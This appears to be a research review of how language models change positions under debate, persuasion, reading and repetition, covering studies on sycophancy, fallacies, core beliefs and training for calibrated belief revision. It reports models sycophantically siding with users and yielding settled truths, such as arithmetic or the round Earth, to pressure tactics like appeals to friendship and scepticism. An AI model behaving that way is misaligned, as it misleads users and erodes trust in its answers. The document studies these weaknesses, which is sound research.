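The conversations were about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 possibly harmful requests. In one dilemma, a city has to decide whether street artists may put on a loud performance although it has not yet processed their sound permit. In the debates, both models argued for their own side in any way they liked. In the other conversations, which ran for ten rounds, only one model tried to persuade, and it had to rely on a single technique. The models changed these shares of their positions:

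| What the other model relied on | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything (open debate) | 54.7% | 24.9% | 24.4% | 44.4% |
| Facts and research | 72.7% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| The listener's own values | 60.8% | 22.8% | 22.8% | 41.7% |
| What most people do or expect | 62.9% | 22.4% | 23.9% | 41.1% |
| Empathy with those affected | 65.7% | 29.3% | 24.4% | 38.3% |
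| Support from respected figures | 64.4% | 15.1% | 24.4% | 42.2% |

A model that responds to reasons should give more weight to facts than to the names of important people. Claude 4 Sonnet gave more weight to facts, as did GPT-5 to a lesser extent. GPT-OSS-120B moved about equally for every technique, and DeepSeek V3.1 moved slightly more for respected figures. The ranking of techniques also depends on the measure. When GPT-5 rated its agreement from 0 to 100, appeals to values moved it most and empathy moved it least, although empathy had come second on the either-or questions. These results don't show whether better arguments move models more, because nobody graded the arguments for quality.

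The 54.7% combines changes in moral opinion with changes in whether a model would answer a harmful request. Geng and colleagues explain that Claude often refused these requests and could then persuade its partner that they were dangerous, so some of GPT-5's changes were probably from answering to refusing. They also looked for questions on which models disagree, so the rates would probably be lower for questions chosen at random.

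Stated positions mostly changed early in the conversation, and further rounds added little. *AMEL* (2026) found a similar pattern without any persuasion. It gave models a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts on other items, then asked for a verdict on a new one. The bias from this history was about as large after five earlier verdicts as after fifty.

Newer assistants still give way when users argue with them. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested 13 assistants, including Claude Opus 4.6, in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*. Simulated users on opposite sides of 38 topics talked to the assistants in Brazilian Portuguese. The median assistant sided with whichever user it was talking to on 50% of topics when users kept asking for its opinion, and on 79% when they argued their case.

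### Reading a book

For the reading task, Geng and colleagues gave the models up to 80,000 words from each of fourteen works and asked for a summary. Seven works were conservative, such as Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*, and seven were progressive, such as Karl Marx's *Capital*. In the research task, the models searched the web for material about the same works. Before and after, they answered 51 questions on policies such as gun control and rent control.

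| Model | Positions changed after reading | Positions changed after web research |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |

The fourteen works changed an average of 27.2% of Grok 4's answers, though the paper's abstract describes this figure as the effect of texts from the opposing side. The conservative works changed 34.2% of its answers and the progressive ones 20.2%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models had more room to move right because they started out leaning left. Longer extracts from conservative works moved the models further, while progressive works tended to have an effect early or not at all.

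Geng and colleagues tested which parts of a book mattered by deleting up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each policy question. Three conservative works had changed 90% of Grok 4's answers on ten selected questions, and they still changed between 83% and 90% after the deletions. The researchers conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its content on the topic. But when Grok 4 read only the relevant sentences, 77% to 90% of its answers changed, so either those sentences or the rest of the book seems to have been enough. The deletions also don't remove every relevant argument. A book's case for caution about replacing old institutions can bear on rent control even if the book never mentions rent.

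Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, tested newer models on 24 everyday decisions in organisations, such as whether to check something once more, and compared their answers with and without extra text to read first. Without it, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about 50% of the time. This fell to 0.5% after it read an account of things going wrong and rose to 67% after an account of things going well. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 41%, 0.7% and 83%.

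Becoming more careful after reading about failures may be sensible, but how models responded to irrelevant product reviews is harder to defend. Zheng and colleagues asked five open models to pick the cheapest product that met a list of requirements, and some also saw reviews of irrelevant features such as the packaging. Praise for the wrong product made them 19 percentage points more likely to choose it, and criticism of the same product made them 17 points more likely. Almost all of the effect therefore came from exposure to a mention of the product, whether the review was good or bad.

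### What a model says and what it does

Geng and colleagues also measured whether the models' choices changed. In one task, a model acted as a border officer and decided whether to admit applicants, and another model judged which side of the immigration debate the decision supported. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% of its stated positions and 40.0% of its choices, while GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its choices. The persuasion technique made no significant difference to choices. As conversations grew longer, choices kept changing after stated positions had settled.

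Part of this gap may come from the measure. In a published example, the applicant has no documents and the model refuses entry. The judge counts this as support for stricter immigration controls, but an officer who favoured open borders might have to refuse entry too. Similar percentages also don't show that a model's words and choices changed on the same questions.

*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) offers cleaner evidence that a belief in the context can affect later work. The researchers wrote belief, disbelief or neutrality into a web-browsing agent's context just before its task, running 250 trials of each. The agent averaged 5.9 web actions in the belief condition and 7.3 in each of the other two.

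### How often answers change when nothing happens

Models often give different answers to the same question because they choose their words partly at random, so some of the changes after a debate or a book would have happened anyway. Geng and colleagues do not seem to have included a condition in which they asked the same question twice with nothing in between. They report a highly significant statistical test, but it shows that some models changed their answers more often than others, which could happen even if the models differed only in how randomly they answered.

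Models sometimes give different answers to the same question even with no conversation in between. Lopez-Sola and colleagues measured this by asking eight models 42 multiple-choice questions about their worldviews ten times. Two answers to the same question differed 13% of the time on average, from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some questions allowed several choices, so the rate for an either-or question might be lower. People also change their answers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that people questioned ten days apart switched sides in 8.1% of cases, while most simulated respondents running on a Qwen model did so in 15% to 18%.

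The web research results provide a rough check on Geng and colleagues' other figures. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers after research, so asking twice can explain little of the 13.5% it changed after reading, unless the research made its answers steadier. Grok 4's increase from 10.8% after research to 27.2% after reading also looks real. For GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek V3.1, however, reading changed at most about two percentage points more answers than research did, so the books may have had almost no effect.

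Grok 4's ratings from 0 to 100 help separate firm changes from marginal ones. After it read the conservative works, its ratings moved an average of 37 points away from its original side. After it read the progressive works, its ratings hardly moved, although a fifth of its either-or answers changed. Many of those answers were probably close calls. The progressive works may also have strengthened some of Grok 4's existing left-wing positions, which would offset movement away from its original side in the average.

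The moral dilemmas have no such check. GPT-5's 54.7% is far above any of these rates of random change, but GPT-OSS-120B's 24% is close to DeepSeek V4 Flash's rate with no conversation.

### Persuasion towards false answers

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested whether models could be persuaded to give wrong answers, whereas a changed position on street artists is not necessarily a mistake. They used 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a post was hateful. GPT-4o wrote persuasive messages for the wrong answer, and the model under test received up to four of them. After each message, the researchers repeated the question but kept this check out of the conversation, so that it couldn't affect later answers.

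The six models tested date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest, made 82.5% of its changes of position right after the first message. Its average turn of change was between 1.1 and 1.4, depending on the subject. The average for GPT-4o mini was between 3.2 and 5.3. It could exceed four, the number of messages, because the researchers recorded a 6 when a model never changed. Larger models were not always steadier. Qwen 2.5 7B kept its position on 49% of questions, compared with 33% for the 72B version.

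Psychologists have found that people who repeatedly express an attitude become harder to persuade. Huang and colleagues therefore asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with every answer. This made the models easier to persuade in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, though Mistral 7B became more resistant on general knowledge and medicine.

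The researchers offer three possible reasons but tested none of them. Asking for a rating may bring out doubts that would otherwise have had no effect, or the extra task may make it harder for the model to keep to an answer. The rating may also have little connection with what makes an answer stable, though that would explain only why asking for it didn't help, not why it did harm.

Huang and colleagues then trained each model on 400 examples of its own failures, teaching it to identify persuasive tactics and resist them. For comparison, they also tried a simple instruction to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments. The table shows how often the models held out:

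| Model | No help | Instruction only | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Training hardly helped the Llama models, and the instruction alone produced most of the gain in the models that improved. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and the others with a different method, which may explain part of its lead. A high score does not prove good judgement, because every message argued for a wrong answer and a model that had learned to reject all arguments would score 100%.

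### Beliefs that should be hard to give up

Some beliefs seem too basic to lose in an argument. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *On Certainty* that all inquiry relies on certainties such as "I have hands", which people do not hold because of evidence. Philosophers call these hinge propositions because they must stay in place for doubt about anything else to make sense, as hinges must for a door to turn. W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a web, where changing a belief at the edge, such as where a friend lives, affects few others, but changing one near the centre means revising many.

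*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) draws on both ideas and uses five settled claims: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. Arithmetic is the closest to a hinge, because all counting and measuring depends on it, and Madrid is the least central. Centrality is separate from certainty, since a person can be sure of what she had for breakfast though almost nothing else depends on it. Sokol and colleagues expected a core belief to survive a challenge even when its holder cannot answer it.

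The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They questioned whether a system trained on text can know anything, appealed to friendship and trust, used each model's earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. They gave no evidence against the claims themselves.

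All sixteen models eventually gave way. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. Some of the newer ones rejected those appeals and gave way only to sceptical arguments or to criticism of how they argued.

These results show that a model can yield, but they don't measure how often it does. Sokol and colleagues looked for a line of pressure that worked, and they counted one as working if it succeeded in at least one of five runs. According to their methods section, they stopped a conversation as soon as the model yielded, but according to the caption to their results, every conversation ran for twenty turns. Only the full twenty-turn conversations could show whether models later returned to the truth.

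A more philosophical objection is that Sokol and colleagues counted suspending judgement as "yielding". Ancient sceptics recommended suspending judgement when a question can't be settled, and Descartes tried to doubt even arithmetic. If a model can't answer the argument that it has no way to check its training data, it may reasonably stop asserting what it learned from that data. G. E. Moore would have disagreed. He thought he could be surer that he had hands than of any premise in a sceptic's argument, so he rejected the argument. Sokol and colleagues in effect expect models to respond like Moore, but philosophers still disagree about whether his reply works.

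This defence doesn't cover a model that calls the Earth flat because a user asked the model to trust them. Sokol and colleagues publish examples, but their overall results don't separate such answers from suspended judgement. They excluded answers that a model presented as hypothetical, but a model could also play along without saying so.

Quine held that any belief can be revised, although giving up a central one means revising many others. A model that gives up 2 + 2 = 4 may therefore still have held it as a central belief. A better test of centrality would be whether the model also changed its other sums. After accepting that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described how ships and the stars would look, but that could be mere storytelling. Sokol and colleagues did not run a matching test on people, so how people would respond to the same pressure is unknown.

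The researchers think the models held out when they had a rebuttal and gave way when they had none. If so, models treat even arithmetic as open to argument, although their training text must support it overwhelmingly. That would make them too responsive to argument rather than too attached to what they had absorbed in training. But this interpretation fits the newer models better than the older ones, which gave way to appeals to friendship that contained no argument.

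### Changes in context and changes in weights

Let *p*θ(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer *y* to question *x*. Conversation and training change this probability in different ways:

after a conversation or a book *c*: *p*θ(*y* | *x*, *c*)

after training: *p*θ′(*y* | *x*), where θ′ is the new set of weights

Removing *c* from the context restores the original probability exactly, whereas a probability changed by training applies in every conversation. The two kinds of change are easy to confuse. Geng's AIhub summary, *The malleable mind* (2026), opens by describing Grok 4 as "trained on" 80,000 words of conservative philosophy, when it had only read them in its context.

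Geng and colleagues asked their questions straight after each task and don't establish how long the changes last. Within a long conversation, a change might fade once the subject moves on. It can reach a new conversation only if the text is carried over, for example by a memory feature that stores notes about earlier chats. A developer could also make it permanent through training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues, who found that long dialogues between two copies of a model shift its worldview, suggest training a model to answer as it does after such a dialogue.

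A belief described in the context may also work differently from one trained into the weights. Wu and colleagues found that a trained belief still had an effect after they controlled for how closely each reply resembled their training text. When they described the same belief in a prompt instead, this control reduced its effect from 0.28 to 0.02.

Even so, a conversation can change a model's internal representations as well as its wording. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes an intervention on a model's internal activity that normally made it answer as if every question were factual. After a conversation about chakras, the same intervention had the opposite effect, although the weights had not changed.

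A model may also change its position after a debate simply because it has already made concessions. Those concessions remain in the context alongside the opponent's arguments, and a system trained to continue text tends to stay consistent with what its character has already said. Researchers could test this by showing a fresh copy of the model only the opponent's messages. If its position changed just as often, the messages alone would be enough to explain the effect. If it changed much less often, many of the changes in debate would come from the model keeping to its earlier concessions.

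## Do models respond to the quality of an argument?

A model that changes its answer after reading an argument may have responded to the reasons or to other features of the text, such as a confident tone, an expert's name or repetition of the conclusion. To tell these apart, we need a standard for how much an argument should change a belief.

### How far an argument should move a belief

Bayes's rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, provides such a standard. In odds form it is:

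odds after = odds before × *P*(argument | claim true) / *P*(argument | claim false)

The fraction is the probability that an argument this good would exist if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would exist if the claim were false. Suppose a model is 80% confident that oysters feel no pain, which is odds of 4 to 1. It then reads an argument that they do feel pain, and an argument that good is four times as likely to exist if oysters feel pain as if they don't. The fraction is 1/4, so the odds should fall to 1 to 1 and the model's confidence to 50%.

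If the user pastes the same argument again, the model's confidence should stay at 0.5. The argument is already in the conversation, so a second copy is equally likely whether or not oysters feel pain, and the fraction is 1. If the model counted each copy as new evidence, repeated exposure would lower its confidence to 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) after the second copy and to about 0.06 after the third.

By this standard, a model should hardly change its answer when a user repeats Peter Singer's case against eating meat, if that case appeared many times in its pretraining data. But models often fail to recall what they have stored, as Calderon and colleagues found for facts. A familiar argument could therefore legitimately change an answer if the model had not already taken it into account.

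Nobody can quantify the fraction for most moral arguments, but researchers can still test some consequences of the rule. An irrelevant argument should not change a belief, repeating an argument should have no further effect, and a sound argument should move a belief further than a flawed one for the same conclusion.

### Relevant and irrelevant arguments

The clearest evidence that content matters comes from Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, who wrote 30 contentious questions about history, politics and religion. Each came with three to seven one-sentence arguments for one answer, 132 in all. Five models answered every question 50 times, with and without the arguments. In a further test, the models received arguments that belonged to a different question. The table shows how often each model's majority answer was "yes",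 the answer the original arguments supported, when the arguments came as a plain paragraph:

| Model | No arguments | The question's own arguments | Arguments from another question in the same class | Arguments from another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13% | 60% | 20% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 43% | 7% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 40% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 43% | 23% | 7% |
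| Mistral 7B | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Irrelevant arguments left the models about where they started, or lower, so one-sided text alone did not persuade them. The two smallest models did worse when they had to answer "I agree" or "I disagree". Mistral 7B agreed with 57% of the statements both after a paragraph of relevant arguments and after arguments about another topic in the same class.

Cisneros-Velarde also presented the same arguments as a dialogue in which the model had supposedly agreed with each one. On agree-or-disagree questions, the dialogue produced more agreement than the plain paragraph in seven of ten comparisons. The arguments were identical, so the extra agreement presumably came from the model staying consistent with its supposed earlier replies.

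This experiment tests relevance more than quality, because all the arguments were on topic and free of known falsehoods, and none was deliberately weak. A model that responded to the general position a relevant paragraph supported, without following any of its reasoning, would have produced much the same results.

### Repetition

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) compared new evidence with repeated evidence, using web pages on questions such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each model first answered without any documents. It then received up to ten documents against its answer, either different pages or paraphrases of a single page.

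| Model | Answer changed after different documents | Answer changed after paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

A Bayesian reader would learn little from the second paraphrase and almost nothing from the tenth, so these figures look like a simple effect of exposure. However, the average question had fewer than five documents on each side, so the different documents may often have run out while the paraphrases continued. The paraphrases may also have been clearer than text from the web, because a language model wrote them.

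Other results from the same study suggest that the models were responding to more than the number of documents. With only one or two documents, different documents worked better than paraphrases for Llama 3.1 70B. When that model started with one document on each side, extra paraphrases lost much of their advantage, while different documents kept more of theirs. The smaller models did not consistently show this second pattern.

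Repetition can also have an effect without any argument. People tend to rate a repeated claim as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested for this effect in four small models. The models scrolled through five social media feeds in which one statement kept reappearing, then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. If repetition raised every rating, the cause would be general familiarity, which psychologists call mere exposure, rather than a change in what the model treats as true.

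Repeating a statement raised Gemma 3 4B's truth ratings in particular, but it raised Qwen 2.5 7B's ratings of every quality. Llama 3.1 8B rated repeated statements slightly truer but lower on other qualities. GPT-5-nano, the only commercial model, showed no effect on truth ratings. The study compared five appearances with none, so it can't separate the effect of the first appearance, which might be weak evidence, from the effect of the four repeats, which should add no further evidence.

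### Wording and authority

Early research on what persuades models focused on evidence from the web. In 2024, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein gave models pairs of conflicting documents. According to a summary by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, relevant text influenced the models even when people would not consider it credible. More recent experiments keep the claim the same and change only how someone expresses it.

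In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) stated 3,462 false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 ways. They analysed 16 open models with up to 30 billion weights, using only facts that each model knew. Commands ("Remember that..."), appeals to authority, formal language, emotional appeals and the tone people use with small children were more persuasive than average. Hedged statements, questions and reports of what someone's brother believes were less persuasive.

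Some of these differences are reasonable. "Might be" should count for less than "definitely", and a claim from a reference work should count for more than one from a brother. But a childish tone isn't evidence for or against a claim. A model may also answer "London" because it reads the sentence as a request to play along. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was among the more persuasive forms, and "London" is the right answer under that supposition.

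In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions, adding a right or wrong opinion in 21 framings. The most harmful framing was "We think the answer is X", followed by a question about what "we" think. It cut average accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. The next most harmful attributed the answer to an expert in the field and cut accuracy by 16 percentage points. Models gave little weight to an opinion that the user was unsure about. A user's claim to be an expert made almost no difference.

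The result for "we" is hard to interpret, since someone who asks what "we" think may be asking for a shared opinion rather than the truth. The effect of citing an expert is consistent with *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), which found that eight models gave more weight than people do to signs of credibility in real online arguments, and less to emotional appeals. Giving weight to experts is sensible when the experts exist and know the subject, but models usually can't check either.

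### Agreeing because the user agrees

Sycophancy is the best-known way for a model to change its position without a good reason. Researchers have linked it to the human ratings used in post-training. Suppose a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and raters compare a reply that agrees with one that corrects him. If raters choose agreement slightly more often than accuracy warrants, training on their choices makes the model more likely to agree with users on many subjects. Seo and colleagues trace this explanation to early work by Sharma and others, who found that raters may favour agreeable answers.

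Ratings are probably not the whole explanation. Du and colleagues found that base models, which have had no training on ratings, generally accepted false statements at least as often as their post-trained versions did. Qwen3 8B was an exception, accepting 18 percentage points more of the false statements after post-training. Base models may accept false statements because they are trained to predict text, and in ordinary text what one sentence asserts usually remains true in the next.

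An experimenter can separate sycophancy from persuasion by attributing the same claim to someone other than the user. If the effect is only sycophancy, it should shrink. In the study by Seo and colleagues, it grew when the claim came from an expert instead of the user, which suggests deference to testimony more than sycophancy. The separation is imperfect because a user who quotes an expert may seem to share the expert's view. Models followed the claim less when it came from ChatGPT than from any other outside source.

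Another method, used by Nogueira and colleagues, is to have a model talk separately with users on opposite sides of an issue. Each conversation contained only one side's case, so a model that sided with both users was not necessarily sycophantic. Even a careful listener might lean towards the only case they had heard, though they should allow for what an advocate leaves out.

*BASIL* (2025) uses Bayes's rule to separate sycophancy from a rational response to evidence. One measure estimates sycophancy after accounting for the rational response, and another estimates how far sycophancy moves a model from updates consistent with Bayes's rule. Models showed sycophantic shifts across three tasks, and these shifts usually increased errors when the model already tended to update too far. Neither measure requires a known right answer, so researchers could in principle apply them to moral questions.

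### Bad arguments

Two experiments come close to comparing sound arguments with flawed ones for the same conclusion.

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, wrote 19,492 fallacious arguments for wrong answers to 1,952 factual questions. The arguments used ten fallacies, including the straw man, circular reasoning and equivocation, which uses one word in two senses. They tested a model only on questions that it answered correctly at first and did not get wrong after reading the false claim without an argument. They then showed it up to three fallacious arguments.

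How often models resisted a fallacious argument varied greatly with the fallacy. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 405B resisted circular reasoning in 89% of cases but equivocation in only 19%. GPT-4 resisted appeals to authority in 39% of cases, compared with 74% for DeepSeek-V3. All six models are now old. The newest, DeepSeek-V3, resisted in 90% of cases overall on these questions.

The bare claim hadn't changed the models' answers, so something in the added text must have. Shen and colleagues had one language model make up plausible "facts" to support each false claim, and the arguments used them. These facts, rather than the fallacy, could have changed the answers, since a reader who couldn't check them might reasonably become less confident even if the logic was poor. The study had no sound arguments for comparison, so it shows that models can yield to bad arguments, but not that they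 fail to distinguish them from good ones.

Chen and colleagues used arguments written by people on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers took 3,016 pairs of replies, each containing one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. They asked eight models to play the original poster and judge each reply separately. The models disagreed with the real posters in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed with one another much more than with the posters.

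Both people and models favoured longer replies and replies with links. People also favoured replies that brought in new material, while models favoured ones that kept close to the wording of the post. This suggests that a model may underrate an argument that takes an unfamiliar approach. But what persuades a stranger on Reddit is a poor measure of an argument's quality, so the models did not necessarily judge badly when they disagreed with the posters. All the models became harder to persuade when the researchers asked them to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, although the arguments had not changed.

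### Refusing to change

Du et al. and Naphade both found that larger models were harder to sway in most of the model families they tested. This is only a partial improvement. In a study by Seo et al., larger models gave up correct answers less often when the user suggested a wrong one, but they were no better at recovering from their own errors.

*Belief Revision*, by Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, introduces Belief-R, a dataset that tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it. It draws on psychological research into how people suppress an earlier inference. For example, if Anna studies in the library whenever she has an exam, and she has one tomorrow, it seems to follow that she is in the library. A reader who then learns that she can study there only when it is open should no longer be sure.

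Models can also give too much weight to an earlier judgement. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested how models estimated risks for intensive-care patients as new measurements arrived. With the current evidence held fixed, raising the earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26 percentage points. Some influence is reasonable, since an earlier estimate can contain information. But when seeing the earlier judgement changed a model's estimate, the change increased the error more often than it reduced it. Models also responded more strongly to signs that a patient was getting worse than to equally strong signs of improvement.

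*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes a subtler failure, in which a model acknowledges a correction but still bases its answer on the old assumption. This is a reason to test both whether a model concedes a point and what it does afterward.

### BeliefTrack

In most of these studies, someone has to decide how much the model should have changed its view. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, avoided this with BeliefTrack, a benchmark where a program can work out the right answer after every message. In one task, the model has a list of possible rules for sets of three numbers, learns whether particular sets fit the hidden rule, and must name every rule that is still possible.

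Suppose two of the rules are "the numbers increase" and "the sum is over 10", and the model learns that 1, 2, 3 fits. This eliminates the second rule, because the sum is 6. If a later message corrects the result to "does not fit", the model must drop the first rule and restore the second. In the other task, the model uses instrument readings to find a fault in an electrical circuit.

The benchmark measures three kinds of failure: changing the answer when new evidence is merely redundant, failing to change it after a correction, and changing it because of an irrelevant remark. The remarks included agreement with the model, time pressure and claims of authority, and authority did the most damage. These are the rates for Qwen3.5-9B, where a case counts as a failure if the model got it wrong in any of three attempts:

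| Failure | Task | No extra training | Trained on number rules | Trained on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without new information | Number rules | 47.0% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Changed without new information | Circuits | 43.2% | 20.0% | 12.1% |
| Did not follow a correction | Number rules | 60.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| Did not follow a correction | Circuits | 62.7% | 21.4% | 15.9% |
| Followed an irrelevant remark | Number rules | 83.7% | 18.6% | 41.9% |
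| Followed an irrelevant remark | Circuits | 95.4% | 34.9% | 16.3% |

The untrained model changed its position too readily in some cases and not readily enough in others, so making it more or less persuadable across the board would not have fixed the problem. Instructions to track the evidence carefully helped little and sometimes made performance worse. Larger models do better. GPT-5.2, for example, made errors in 20% of cases in a pilot test with irrelevant remarks.

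The training rewarded the model for the overlap between its list and the correct one:

reward = number of rules in both lists / number of rules in either list

If two rules are still possible and the model names them plus a third, it scores 2/3. Training on one task improved performance on the other. It also made the model better at ignoring irrelevant remarks, although the training data contained none. Models can therefore learn to update selectively, at least where a program can check every step, and some of what they learn applies beyond the task they were trained on.

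### Training on trivia

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models to respond to disagreement in conversation. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn, so that every debate branched like a tree. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points of the replies that followed from it. The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternative replies, using equal numbers of examples in which the right move was to hold firm and to give way. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

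| Training | Kept a correct answer under pressure | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Only accepting | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Only resisting | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The model trained only to resist became nearly impossible to correct, and on average it kept its correct answers no more often than the untrained model. Balanced training made the model better at both accepting corrections and keeping correct answers. It also stopped the model from backing down when a user merely asked whether it was sure, a question that had cut its accuracy from 73% to 40% before the training.

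For the 8-billion-weight version of the trained model, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative were enough to predict, in about 96% of cases, whether it would change its answer. How confident the other speaker sounded had no significant effect, which is an improvement on models that follow a confident tone. But these results also suggest that the model was comparing the plausibility of the two answers more than weighing the arguments for them.

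Choosing the more plausible answer works for trivia, because pretraining usually makes the true answer more plausible to the model. But the more plausible answer to whether eating meat is wrong may just be the more common one in the corpus. A model that learned this habit from trivia could become better at defending the majority view in its corpus and less responsive to a good argument against it.

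### From trivia to moral and religious questions

None of these training experiments tested moral or religious questions. The balanced training carried over from trivia to other factual questions, where the rate at which Llama 3.1 70B adopted misinformation fell from 61% to 23%. It also helped in debates about commonsense reasoning. A team of a large and a small model did 5.3 percentage points worse when the large model spoke first, and the training reduced the difference between the two orders to 0.8 points. All of these questions have right answers, as do the tasks in BeliefTrack.

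Two studies offer indirect evidence about other subjects. Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with people about equally often on claims of fact, value and policy. Models might handle arguments about all three in the same way, but agreement was so low throughout that a difference would have been hard to see. In Cisneros-Velarde's experiment, political answers changed most often and religious answers least, but there were only 30 questions, so the difference could reflect the particular questions or arguments.

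Training directly on moral questions would require a reward that doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. *BASIL* proposes training methods that reward updates consistent with Bayes's rule, and its measures don't need an answer key. A simpler reward could penalise a model for changing its view when an argument is repeated or is about another subject, or when only the speaker changes. This would discourage changing a moral view for some bad reasons, but a model could get the full reward by never changing its view. To prevent that, someone would still have to supply arguments that should change the model's view.

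## How steady are models' religious and philosophical positions?

Researchers can test a model's moral or religious positions without an answer key by changing something about a question and checking whether the new answer is compatible with the old one. Different changes reveal different things about the model's reasoning.

### Four kinds of consistency

Suppose a model answers that euthanasia is morally acceptable. A researcher could rephrase the question, ask it in Japanese, or add a system prompt that tells the model it is a tax accountant. She could also ask whether every doctor who performs euthanasia does wrong, since a yes would contradict the first answer.

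| What changes | What to expect if the model reasons | What to expect if it has only absorbed views |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | The same answer, as long as the meaning is the same | The same answer where most writers agree; otherwise the answer may follow the wording |
| The language | The same answer, unless the language changes what the question is about | An answer typical of text in that language, unless text in another language dominates |
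| The role in the system prompt | The same view of its own, though it may voice someone else's | The view that such a person would usually express |
| The question, to one that logically bears on the first | Compatible answers, even on unfamiliar questions | Compatible answers where the same writers usually hold both views |

A view thoroughly absorbed from pretraining could pass all four tests. For example, nearly every modern text that discusses slavery, in any language, condemns it. A model would therefore probably condemn it too, regardless of how someone asked or which respectable job the system prompt gave it.

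Logical consistency is the hardest of the four to learn from exposure alone, but people's views are correlated. Writers who oppose euthanasia often oppose abortion too, so a model could learn to pair the two positions without grasping any principle about human life that connects them. It would need the principle only for questions that few people have written about.

A changed answer isn't always a failure. A model that answers differently when asked to respond as a tax accountant may be playing a part. A thoughtful person may also change her mind about a close case when a new wording makes her notice something she had missed.

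### Rewordings and related questions

Early studies disagreed about whether models had stable values at all. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, tested this with about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, which GPT-4 wrote, paraphrased and translated. They looked at the probability a model gave to each answer and calculated:

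inconsistency = average distance between *P*ᵢ and *C*

Here *P*ᵢ is the set of probabilities for version *i* of a question, and *C* is the set closest overall to those of all the versions. A score of 0 means that the probabilities are the same for every version. For yes-or-no questions the maximum is about 0.46, which a model would reach by switching between complete certainty in yes and complete certainty in no.

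The larger models, with at least 34 billion weights, gave fairly consistent answers across paraphrases and across related questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is acceptable and whether it should be legal. On the related questions, Llama 3 70B averaged 0.19 and its base model 0.12, compared with 0.29 for 84 people.

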